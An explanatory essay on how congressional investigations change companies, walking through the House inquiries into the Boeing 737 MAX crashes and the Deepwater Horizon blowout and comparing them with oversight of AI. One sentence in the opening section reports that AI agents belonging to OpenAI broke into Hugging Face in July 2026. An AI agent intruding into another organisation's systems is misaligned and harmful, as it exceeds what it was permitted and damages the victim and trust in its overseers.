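# What legislative investigations change inside companies: industrial disasters and AI compared

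## How a legislative inquiry works and how it could change a company

A legislative inquiry is an investigation that elected legislators carry out themselves, usually through a committee, by requesting documents and questioning people. The United States Congress has held such inquiries since 1792, when the House of Representatives set up a committee to find out why an American army had lost a battle on the frontier. Legislators usually investigate government officials, but they can also investigate companies. Levin and Bean (2018), a former senator and his long-serving chief investigator, count inquiries into private firms as oversight in the full sense. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018. About 9% of the witnesses came from corporations, compared with 25% from federal agencies.

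Disasters often bring companies before Congress. A House committee investigated Boeing after two 737 MAX airliner crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Several committees questioned BP and its contractors after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and members of Congress wanted answers.

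A hearing has almost no formal power to change companies like these. A committee cannot fine a company, ground an aircraft, take an AI model off the market or dismiss a manager. If a company changes how it designs products, tests them or reports problems, that change comes from a decision by an executive, a board, a regulator, an engineer who chose to speak, or Congress as a whole by passing a law. This section explains how a committee influences those people.

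### The tools, from a briefing to contempt

The mildest tool is the briefing, a private meeting or call in which company staff explain something to legislators or their aides. Any member of Congress can ask for one. Briefings rarely make the news, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal and voluntary contacts as the "unseen but predominant" part of investigations. Under the federal law on false statements, company staff who lie in a briefing for a committee investigation can face up to five years in prison, even if they are not under oath.

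The next step is an oversight letter, a written request for answers or documents. Any member of Congress can send one, and the recipient doesn't have to reply. Rapallo (2026) points out in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that a letter from a committee chair is no more binding than one from the most junior member of the minority party, unless a subpoena follows. A subpoena is more likely to follow the chair's letter. Companies mostly cooperate without one. In a two-year investigation of drug prices, for example, a House committee collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without subpoenas.

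Voluntary testimony takes place at a hearing, a public or closed session in which a committee questions witnesses. The chair picks the subject, the date and most of the witnesses. Other members can question the witnesses who attend and sometimes get them to make a promise during the hearing. They can also invite a witness of their own, but an executive can decline the invitation.

In a transcribed interview, committee staff question a witness in private while a stenographer records the conversation. A deposition is stricter because the witness testifies under oath, and committees with the right authority can compel a witness to attend. Private questioning suits investigations of complicated technical failures. The Congressional Research Service notes that witnesses may be more candid in private, and that staff can check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. Staff can also find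 out which witnesses know the facts, and the chief executive may well not be one of them.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Party control affects who can issue one. The majority party controls a chamber and its committees, and the senior minority-party member on a committee is its ranking member. In the House, nearly every committee lets its chair issue subpoenas alone. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent or a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service lists two exceptions where the chair can act alone, the committee that handles homeland security and its investigations subcommittee.

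Any member of a House committee may propose a subpoena during a hearing, but the motion needs a majority, so minority members cannot compel a witness without votes from the other party. A ranking member also cannot open an official committee investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Rapallo gives examples of subpoena votes from 2025. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee twice moved to subpoena Elon Musk and lost both times. A Democrat on one of its subcommittees did win a subpoena for the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, over the chair's opposition, because several Republicans voted for it. Democrats take over both chambers, and the subpoena power, on January 3, 2027.

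Contempt is the last resort against someone who defies a subpoena. For criminal contempt, the full House or Senate normally votes to refer the witness to federal prosecutors, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison. But prosecutors may decline the case, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. Congress can instead turn to a civil suit, in which a judge can order the witness to comply. Each chamber also has an old power to arrest and hold people itself, which neither has used since the 1930s. All of these measures are rare, and Rapallo counts 23 floor votes on contempt between 1980 and 2022.

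Companies therefore answer mainly because refusing would look worse or because they expect a subpoena. They also have fewer legal grounds for withholding information than they would in court. Individual witnesses keep their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, but committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, though in practice they often negotiate over it.

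### How a committee differs from other investigators

An accident board is a permanent body, separate from the regulator, that investigates the causes of accidents. The American example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), employs engineers, examines wreckage and data, and publishes a probable cause with recommendations that it cannot enforce. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which keeps its investigations separate from decisions about who pays.

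A regulator writes and enforces rules. Unlike a legislative committee, it can withhold an approval, impose a fine or stop an operation. It may also have to explain its own failure, since it approved the product or inspected the site, which is one reason to want an outside investigator. A presidential commission is a temporary panel, usually of outside experts, that reports and then dissolves. Its powers depend on what the President and Congress give it. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, had no subpoena power.

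A court decides whether somebody broke the law or owes money. Congress may not do that; the Supreme Court has said that it is not "a law enforcement or trial agency". Witnesses before a committee have no right to cross-examine other witnesses or present evidence, and the committee does not have to prove a charge. It needs only a legislative purpose, which covers almost any subject on which Congress could pass a law, and it may pursue leads that turn up nothing. Its report can therefore cover a firm's budgets, schedules and management in a way that a verdict seldom does. The report is signed by politicians, though, and is less reliable than a verdict as a finding of guilt.

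Aviation in 2019 had nearly all of these institutions, though no presidential commission. It had the NTSB and its counterparts in the countries where the two aircraft crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified aircraft and could ground them, and prosecutors and courts. Offshore drilling in 2010 had a regulator, the Minerals Management Service, the courts and, soon after the blowout, a presidential commission. It had no accident board clearly assigned to it. The Chemical Safety Board, which normally investigates industrial plants, investigated the disaster, but the rig's owner contested its authority offshore.

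The gaps are larger for AI in 2026. Courts can hear cases, and agencies with general powers, such as those that police consumer deception, can act within those powers. But no standing accident board investigates AI failures, and no agency is required by law to certify models as the FAA certifies airliners. When something goes wrong at a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general models), a congressional committee is one of the few public bodies that can demand the internal record and publish it. A weak inquiry therefore does more harm, because there may be no better one to make up for it.

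### Five routes from scrutiny to change

An inquiry can change a company most directly by forcing disclosure. The company hands over emails, test results or safety reports, the committee publishes them, and managers can no longer treat a known problem as private. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. Legislators' preparation makes a large difference. The American Economic Liberties Project's *How Your Member Can Use Oversight to Tackle Corporate Power* (2021) compares two appearances by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. After the first, in April 2018, the press mocked the legislators for not understanding the internet. At the second, in July 2020, a House subcommittee confronted him with internal emails. The project is an advocacy group, and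 the headlines it quotes show who performed better at the hearings, not whether Facebook changed. Better evidence would be the release of internal material that the firm had not published, followed by a change in the specific practice the material describes.

An inquiry can change companies by leading to new law, and committees like to advertise this effect. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, a page from the watchdog group POGO, credits the Senate's inquiry into the sinking of the Titanic with better maritime safety laws. Roll Call's *Oversight Never Ended at Energy and Commerce* (2007), an insider's article, asserts that the House committee's investigations of Enron, WorldCom and other companies directly resulted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting. That is the committee's assessment of its own work, and the bankruptcies would have put pressure on Congress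 even without its hearings. Convincing evidence would include a statute that closes a gap the inquiry had identified, and proof that companies then complied with it.

A committee can also press the regulator, which then presses the company. It can call in the agency's head, and Congress controls the agency's budget and legal authority. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for the job. Much of this oversight gets little public attention. A researcher interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton put the number of oversight hearings at around 300 a year, most of them aimed at small changes in agency practice. Signs of this influence would be a new rule, a tougher inspection or a withdrawn approval soon after the questioning. This kind of pressure is direct in aviation but barely exists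 in AI, which has no dedicated regulator.

An inquiry can also put pressure on a company's leaders. A bad hearing can worry shareholders, customers and possible buyers, and the board may decide that a safety programme is cheaper than another year of scrutiny. Covington's *Evaluating Congressional Investigation Risk in Deal Diligence* (2026), another piece of legal advice, treats a possible congressional investigation as something to check before buying a company. Morrison Foerster expects state attorneys general to use committee reports as road maps, and plaintiffs' lawyers may draw on them as well. Signs of this pressure include an executive's departure, a new board committee, a change in how managers earn bonuses, or a fall in the share price on the day of the hearing. These signs are hard to interpret because a disaster can cause all of them without any action by Congress.

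An inquiry could also change a company through its employees. An engineer who has lost an argument inside the company may see that a legislator will listen, and become a whistleblower, someone who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to an outside body or the public. Colleagues who stay silent in public may still find it easier to win the next internal argument, because people don't want a committee to read their emails aloud. If this works, it changes the firm's safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people report hazards and whether managers act on them. The result would be more reports, fewer reprisals and better answers in staff surveys, though more reports could mean either that people trust the system more or that the product has become more dangerous.

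### Police patrols and fire alarms

How long any of these routes operates depends partly on what starts the inquiry. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. The Congressional Research Service gives veterans' hospitals as an example of the second kind. In 2014, the press and an inspector general reported long waiting times and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and then passed a law.

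McCubbins and Schwartz answered critics who thought Congress neglected oversight by arguing that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct it to problems that somebody cares about. The theory concerns government agencies but also applies to companies, except that for a dangerous technology the alarm may be the accident itself. Crashes, blowouts and network breaches draw legislators' attention after the harm is done, and a whistleblower's warning is one of the few alarms that can come earlier.

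The other weakness is that an inquiry started by an alarm tends to get the most attention near the beginning, so the company can wait for the next scandal to displace it. Patrols recur, and according to the manual, agency officials are noticeably influenced by knowing that committees will call them regularly. There is no obvious reason why executives would be different, but Congress has no yearly budget hearing for Boeing or OpenAI.

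In either kind of oversight, legislators also know less than the people they oversee. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who assume that expert agencies will systematically mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. The first view looks stronger when legislators are overseeing a company that alone has the test data.

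### Theatre, or a threat of law

Many people who watch hearings conclude that they are theatre. WilmerHale's *It's Not Just Jan. 6* (2022) reports the traditional view that congressional investigations are mainly a play for headlines and a way to browbeat targets into changing their behaviour. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to voters and interest groups, and often do so when responding to fire alarms. Congressional Research Service analysts list favourable publicity and electoral support among the ordinary purposes of oversight. Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025) reports that Big Tech was the most investigated industry in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, but the number of investigations measures attention rather than results.

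The theatre view is right about legislators' motives, but an inquiry held for show can still have effects. Ban and colleagues found that committees choose witnesses partly for partisan reasons, but also that they call more researchers and agency officials when no bill is yet under consideration, as one would expect if they were trying to learn something. And a chair who wants only a headline may get it by publishing a damaging document, which is then public whatever the motive.

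A more demanding objection is that hearings work only when law follows, or when the company believes it will. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models bargaining between a committee and an agency that does not know how determined the committee is. Because hearings take effort, a committee can use them to show that it is likely to draft and pass a bill overruling the agency. The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, determined and half-hearted committees behave alike, so the agency learns nothing from a hearing. In the other, the agency can tell some groups of committees from others and adjusts its offer. The model is about agencies, but an executive facing a committee must also guess whether a bill is coming, and has little reason to spend money on the committee's complaint if none is.

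This matters for AI because Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely in the next Congress and expects hearings and requests for information instead. If inquiries change companies only through legislation, as the strict version of the objection holds, these could leave AI companies unchanged. That version probably goes too far, because inquiries can disclose information and encourage insiders without a statute, and a company may reform early to head off a bill, leaving no law to count. The objection can still be tested, since it implies that changes should be larger and last longer where Congress legislated.

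### Telling whether an inquiry caused a change

Three tests help to sort real effects from coincidence and public relations.

1. Did the change follow the scrutiny? A reform that a company had already approved before the first letter arrived is not a result of the letter. Dates of decisions matter more here than dates of announcements, since a firm can save an old plan for the week of the hearing. Anticipation complicates this, because executives who expect an inquiry may act before it starts.

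2. Did it outlast attention? A new safety committee is easy to announce. It counts for more if it still meets, has a budget and sometimes delays a product several years after the cameras have gone. Congress can help by checking, and the Congressional Research Service names follow-through on recommendations among the marks of effective oversight, but a committee's interest and its membership both change with elections.

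3. Could something else explain it? After a disaster, a company faces grieving families, regulators, prosecutors, insurers and nervous customers all at once. Boeing had to fix the 737 MAX's flight-control software to get the aircraft back in the air, and the FAA's grounding order would have forced that without a single hearing. The evidence for a committee's influence is better when the change answers something that the committee alone had uncovered, or when a similar firm that escaped questioning did not make it.

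## The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX

### The crashes and MCAS

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board and bringing the death toll to 346. In both aircraft, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

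Boeing added MCAS because of the MAX's engines. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, the company had put larger engines on a 1960s airliner design. The 737 sits so low to the ground that engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre the FAA requires, pilots felt the control column go slack when it should have resisted smoothly. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

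MCAS relied on a reading of the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Every MAX has two sensors for this angle, but the original software used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots pulled up. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the inquiry, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Two cockpit switches could stop these movements by cutting power to the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record using the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew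 did not learn of the remedy.

### How the committee built its record

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began its inquiry three days after the second crash (DeFazio and Larsen, 2019). Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, chaired the committee. Rick Larsen, a Democrat whose Washington State district includes Boeing factories, chaired its aviation subcommittee. They sent the first requests for records to Boeing and the FAA on April 1, 2019. Over 18 months the committee wrote 23 oversight letters, 12 of them asking for records, and received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

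The House Transportation Committee's summary of its methods mentions no subpoenas, although a majority chair could credibly threaten one. At the committee's October 2019 hearing, DeFazio described Boeing as cooperative in handing over documents and letting the committee use them in public (*The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019, hearing transcript).

The FAA was slower to produce records. In June 2019 it told committee staff that 592,915 of its emails mentioned MCAS or the sensors. That November the committee narrowed its request to 13 searches of the records of 27 officials. By September 2020 the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, still would not say which searches it had run. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly described similar trouble, so the complaint came from both parties.

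The House Transportation Committee's archived web page, *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, lists five hearings. The aviation subcommittee held the first three, on May 15, June 19 and July 17, 2019. In May, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, agreed that MCAS was a safety-critical system but, by DeFazio's account, could not explain why the agency had approved it when it relied on a single sensor. Pilots testified in June, including Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. The full committee questioned Boeing's chief executive on October 30.

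The last hearing, on December 11, examined the FAA. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that DeFazio asked the agency's new head, Stephen Dickson, to investigate why it had not grounded the aircraft after the first crash. The agency's analysis at that time had projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if the fault was not fixed, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Ed Pierson, a former supervisor at the MAX factory, also testified that day.

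House Transportation Committee staff conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers, some through a link on the committee's website. In October 2019 DeFazio said that the committee had asked to interview Boeing employees but had to wait in line behind the Justice Department. Staff interviewed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, that December. They did not interview Michael Teal, the MAX programme's former chief project engineer, or Keith Leverkuhn, its former general manager, until May 2020, when they spoke by video. The committee's transcript of the Teal interview lists Republican staff and Boeing's lawyers among those present.

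The House Transportation Committee first published preliminary findings. Its press release of March 6, 2020, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, lists five areas of concern, which became the five themes of the final report. DeFazio and Larsen released that 238-page report, which contains more than six dozen findings, on September 16, 2020.

### Pressure, assumptions and concealment

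The production pressure on Boeing is clearest in its contract with Southwest Airlines. In December 2011 Boeing promised the airline a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing's managers therefore had a reason to resist any feature that pilots would have to practise in a simulator. In 2013 they turned down an engineer's request for a computer-based check on the aircraft's speed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have led to a simulator requirement.

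In its findings on faulty assumptions, the House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for letting a single sensor trigger MCAS and for counting on pilots to handle a malfunction. On December 17, 2015, an engineer had asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable if the sensor failed. The following March, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of component failures for the more powerful system.

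The third theme, a "culture of concealment", rests partly on a warning that didn't work. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to correct the software. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. A manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but told the committee that Boeing had to supply a working one once it was part of the approved design.

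Pilots also did not know about MCAS itself. On March 30, 2016, within hours of the decision to strengthen the software, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. Committee staff could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the request with the decision to strengthen MCAS.

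### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, check their employer's designs against FAA rules. The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency cannot do every check itself. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, notes that Congress had expanded the practice several times. The committee was therefore investigating the results of Congress's own policy.

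The committee's fourth theme is that these representatives had a conflict of interest. A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Perceived pressure doesn't prove that anyone approved an unsafe part, but the committee's staff also documented four instances in the MAX programme in which, in their view, representatives had failed to act for the FAA.

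In one of these instances, in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser automatically. They feared that calling it a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that this person told the FAA about it. In 2016 another representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

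Committee staff acknowledged that some of these omissions broke no rule. An honest representative could therefore follow the rules and still leave the regulator unaware of a hazard. This problem is narrower than delegation as a whole, and a duty to disclose such information might solve it. Sam Graves of Missouri, the committee's ranking member and a pilot, pointed out that the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation experts that had examined the certification, had not called for an end to delegation.

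The fifth theme, Boeing's influence over the FAA, concerns decisions by the agency's own managers. One example involves another aircraft, the 787. Boeing had used copper foil to protect the 787's wing fuel tanks from lightning, but in late 2018 it decided to leave the foil out. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

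Bahrami told staff that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver anything unapproved. An FAA official countered that managers come under pressure to approve wings that are already built. Managers are entitled to overrule their experts, and one reversal could be an honest disagreement, but the committee had a second case, in which managers overruled 18 of the agency's own staff over the MAX's rudder cable. In a draft FAA survey from February 2020, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

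### An unsafe aircraft that complied with the rules

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The FAA's Boeing office had begun a review of MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. A February 8 draft found no violations and nothing that required correction, although it noted some questionable assumptions. The FAA never finished the review. Data in the file show that an employee opened and printed the draft on March 11, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The Department of Transportation refused to give the committee a copy because the document was a draft, but let staff read it remotely.

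Boeing and the FAA both judged the process compliant, but it produced an unsafe aircraft. DeFazio called that "mind-boggling", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, an NPR report. The broken sensor alert was an exception. Aircraft without a working alert did not match the approved design, and the committee criticised the FAA for not acting on this.

Regulators could have punished Boeing under existing law if it had broken the rules. But if the rules allowed a single sensor to move the tail and let the company keep alarming test results to itself, a fine would not stop the next aircraft from being certified in the same way. Congress would have to change the rules, as it did in a certification law at the end of 2020.

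### One test result, from a simulator to the public record

One test result shows what access to files can add to testimony. Early in the MAX programme, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. An engineer discussed the result with two test pilots in an email on November 1, 2012. Levin, who saw an email of that date, reports that its writer noted the long reaction time and asked whether Boeing should raise the system's risk rating. A higher rating might have led to a more thorough safety review.

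Boeing then recorded the result in a coordination sheet, an internal document that set out what MCAS had to do. The House Transportation Committee found the 10-second warning in six versions of the sheet, dated from July 2015 to June 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it and did not report it to the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of giving any of the sheets to the agency and had not been required to.

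Boeing gave the sheets to the committee, but they carried export-control markings that had to be dealt with before publication. When DeFazio moved to release a batch of such documents on October 30, 2019, Sam Graves reserved the right to object because China might want American aviation technology. He then withdrew the reservation, saying he wanted answers too. Two versions of the sheet entered the public record, and DeFazio showed the key passage on a screen to Boeing's chief executive.

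Testimony alone would probably have produced a much weaker account. Asked about reaction times, Boeing's witnesses correctly said that four seconds was a long-standing industry assumption. The sheets showed that Boeing had evidence against relying on that assumption, had kept repeating the evidence for three years, and had updated it four months before the first crash. The sheets also allowed staff to ask other people about the test. Bahrami had not heard of it by December 2019, five weeks after the hearing had made it news. Teal said in his interview that he had not known of it when he approved the more powerful MCAS, nor had he known that the software used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

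The document is good evidence that people inside Boeing knew of the hazard, but weaker evidence of how an average crew would have coped, because it records one slow reaction in 2012. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, testified that the company had considered the 10-second case and then tested pilots in the simulator, who typically reacted in four seconds. Earlier in the questioning, however, DeFazio had cited the report on the Lion Air crash, which put the pilots' reaction at eight seconds. HeraldNet reports that Boeing also mentioned the catastrophic potential in a presentation to the FAA seven weeks after the first crash, before the second one.

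### Muilenburg's testimony

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on October 29, 2019, the first anniversary of the Lion Air crash, and before the House committee the next day. He apologised to the victims' relatives in the room, said that Boeing had made mistakes with MCAS, and described three changes to the software: it would compare both sensors, activate only once, and never push harder than a pilot could counteract with the control column.

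DeFazio asked why Boeing had not connected both sensors from the start. Muilenburg answered that the company would have decided differently if it had known then what it knew now. DeFazio had just displayed the 2015 email in which an engineer raised the same question. Hamilton said the email showed an open culture in which engineers questioned things, and that Boeing's normal process had found a single sensor reliable enough. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because Boeing had considered the question in 2015 and found no cause for alarm. When DeFazio asked whether Boeing had shown regulators the 10-second document, Muilenburg said he could not speak to it.

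Testimony corrected one impression left by the documents, that Boeing had missed a chance to save both aircraft when it dropped an MCAS warning light. DeFazio showed a cockpit design from November 2012 that included the light. Hamilton explained that it would have come on only if MCAS failed to activate. In the crashes MCAS activated when it should not have, so the light would have stayed dark, though pilots would still have learned from it that the system existed.

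The Senate hearing exposed a weakness of voluntary disclosure. In February 2019, Boeing had given the Justice Department messages between two of its technical pilots, Mark Forkner and Patrik Gustavsson. Business Jet Traveler quotes Senator Ted Cruz complaining that Boeing had not given them to the FAA or to his subcommittee, which held a hearing on the crashes in March. When Wicker asked a similar question, Muilenburg said he had relied on the company's lawyers to inform the appropriate authorities. Without a subpoena, a company can decide which investigator sees a damaging document first, and a legislature may not know what to ask for.

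Muilenburg also told the House committee that Boeing's board had a permanent safety committee, that the company had set up a new safety organisation, and that all 50,000 engineers now reported up to the chief engineer. Boeing had made these decisions before he testified, so his questioning that day cannot have caused them. But the inquiry had been running for seven months, and executives may have acted partly because they expected to be asked what they had done.

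The chairs told colleagues that Muilenburg's answers were consistent with "a culture of concealment and opaqueness", according to Reuters' *U.S. House Democrats to continue probe after Boeing testimony* (2019). On November 15 the House Transportation Committee (2019) announced written questions for him, including what Boeing knew after the first crash about the risk of a faulty sensor, and whether he stood by his statement that MCAS did not require pilot training.

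### Objections from Republicans, Boeing and reporters

Democratic staff wrote the final report alone, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. Sam Graves said that the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". He and Garret Graves of Louisiana, the senior Republican on the aviation subcommittee, wanted Congress to act on aviation experts' recommendations instead. At the October hearing, Sam Graves had argued that accidents happen when several layers of protection fail together, and that Congress should also look at airlines' maintenance and pilot training. He noted that the Ethiopian crew never reduced takeoff power, which made the aircraft much harder to control by hand. He said he did not blame the pilots or absolve Boeing, and that as a pilot he too disliked having equipment on board that he didn't know about.

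The dates give his complaint some support. The chairs wrote of a culture of concealment in November 2019, and all five themes were in print in March 2020, two months before staff interviewed the two men who had led the programme. But staff already had Boeing's files, and the interviews mostly made the company look worse. In their statements, Republicans attacked the report's framing but did not identify any misquoted document. Partisanship more likely affected which of the 600,000 pages staff chose to print and how much space they gave to the airlines. The report mentions doubts about maintenance at both airlines only briefly.

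Boeing disputed the charge of concealment. One of its lawyers wrote in a letter of September 3, 2020, that employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The House Transportation Committee accepted that Boeing "did not hide MCAS from regulators" but argued that the company had played it down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had reached a similar view, finding that separate parts of the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, so the agency's specialists could not easily see what the system could do. The evidence that Boeing concealed information is stronger for the pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, and for the airlines that bought aircraft with an alert that did not work.

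In public, Boeing was more conciliatory, saying that it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and its mistakes and had made fundamental changes. The FAA promised to work with the committee on improvements, but its lawyer had complained at the start of Bahrami's interview that committee staff would not provide questions in advance, making it hard for Bahrami to recall documents and events. This may explain some of the memory gaps that the report criticises.

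Several other investigations covered the same ground. The National Transportation Safety Board issued recommendations in September 2019, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the Indonesian investigators reported in October. The witness list in Cantwell (2019), *Q&A at Commerce Committee, Science & Transportation Hearing*, shows that the chairmen of the Safety Board and the Joint Authorities review appeared at the same Senate hearing as Muilenburg. The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline in June 2020. Newspapers also investigated, and the committee's report cites the *Seattle Times* and the *New York Times* for basic points such as why the MAX needed MCAS.

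WHYY found "little new information" in the final report, though it said the report appeared to be the most comprehensive account of the roles of Boeing and the FAA. This was partly because the committee had already published its best material. DeFazio had released the coordination sheets, the 2015 email and the survey of representatives at the hearing eleven months before the report came out in September 2020. The interview transcripts were new, including Teal's admission that he had approved MCAS without understanding it. An inquiry that releases documents as it goes will usually have little new information in its final report, so the report's novelty is a poor measure of what the inquiry uncovered.

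The overlap makes it harder to credit the committee with a change at Boeing. The grounding order that forced Boeing to fix MCAS came on March 13, 2019, before the committee had sent its first request for records. The committee's contribution is clearer in its evidence on delegated certification and on test results that nobody had to disclose. But in November 2018, shortly after the first crash though for unrelated reasons, the FAA had already opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on authorized representatives. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected the reply.

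## The inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon blowout

### The blowout and its regulator

On the evening of April 20, 2010, gas rose from an oil well called Macondo and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the well, about a mile under water, for 87 days until engineers capped it on July 15. BP held the lease and designed the well, Halliburton cemented it, and Transocean owned the rig.

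The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's royalties from them, so it had an interest in more drilling. It also wrote and enforced the safety rules. Five days before the blowout, BP applied for an amended permit covering the last stretch of steel pipe in the well, and the agency approved it the same day. The Interior Department broke the agency up after the disaster.

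### The June letter on well design

The Energy and Commerce Committee led the main investigation in the House. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the committee, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, chaired its oversight subcommittee. Ten days after the blowout, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2010) asked BP for documents on possible causes and any complaints about deepwater projects that workers had sent to the company's ombudsman. By mid-June, staff had reviewed 30,000 pages from BP and received more than 50 hours of briefings, according to the transcript of Stupak's third hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Role of BP in the Deepwater Horizon Explosion and Oil Spill* (2013). Michael Burgess of Texas, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, praised the staff's work as bipartisan, whereas no Republican said the same of the later Boeing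 report.

On June 14, three days before BP's chief executive was due to testify, Waxman and Stupak sent him a 14-page letter and made it public. They questioned five decisions made in the last days of work on the well (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2010). Most of the decisions concerned the cement that BP pumped around the steel pipe, or casing, to stop gas from rising between the pipe and the rock.

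| Decision | What BP did | Safer course, according to the letter | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | Ran a single string of pipe from the seabed to the bottom, with two barriers to gas outside it | Hang a shorter liner and add a second pipe above it, for four barriers | $7 million to $10 million, and at least three days |
| Centralizers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole | Used 6 | Use 21, as Halliburton recommended | 10 hours |
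| Cement bond log, an acoustic test of the seal | Sent the test crew home | Run the test | 9 to 12 hours, and a test costing over $128,000 (cancelling cost $10,000) |
| Drilling mud | Circulated 261 barrels | Circulate all of it and check it for gas | Up to 12 hours |
| Lockdown sleeve, which holds down the seal at the wellhead | Left it for later | Install it first | No estimate |

BP had reason to hurry. The rig cost it about $500,000 a day to lease and was 43 days late for its next location.

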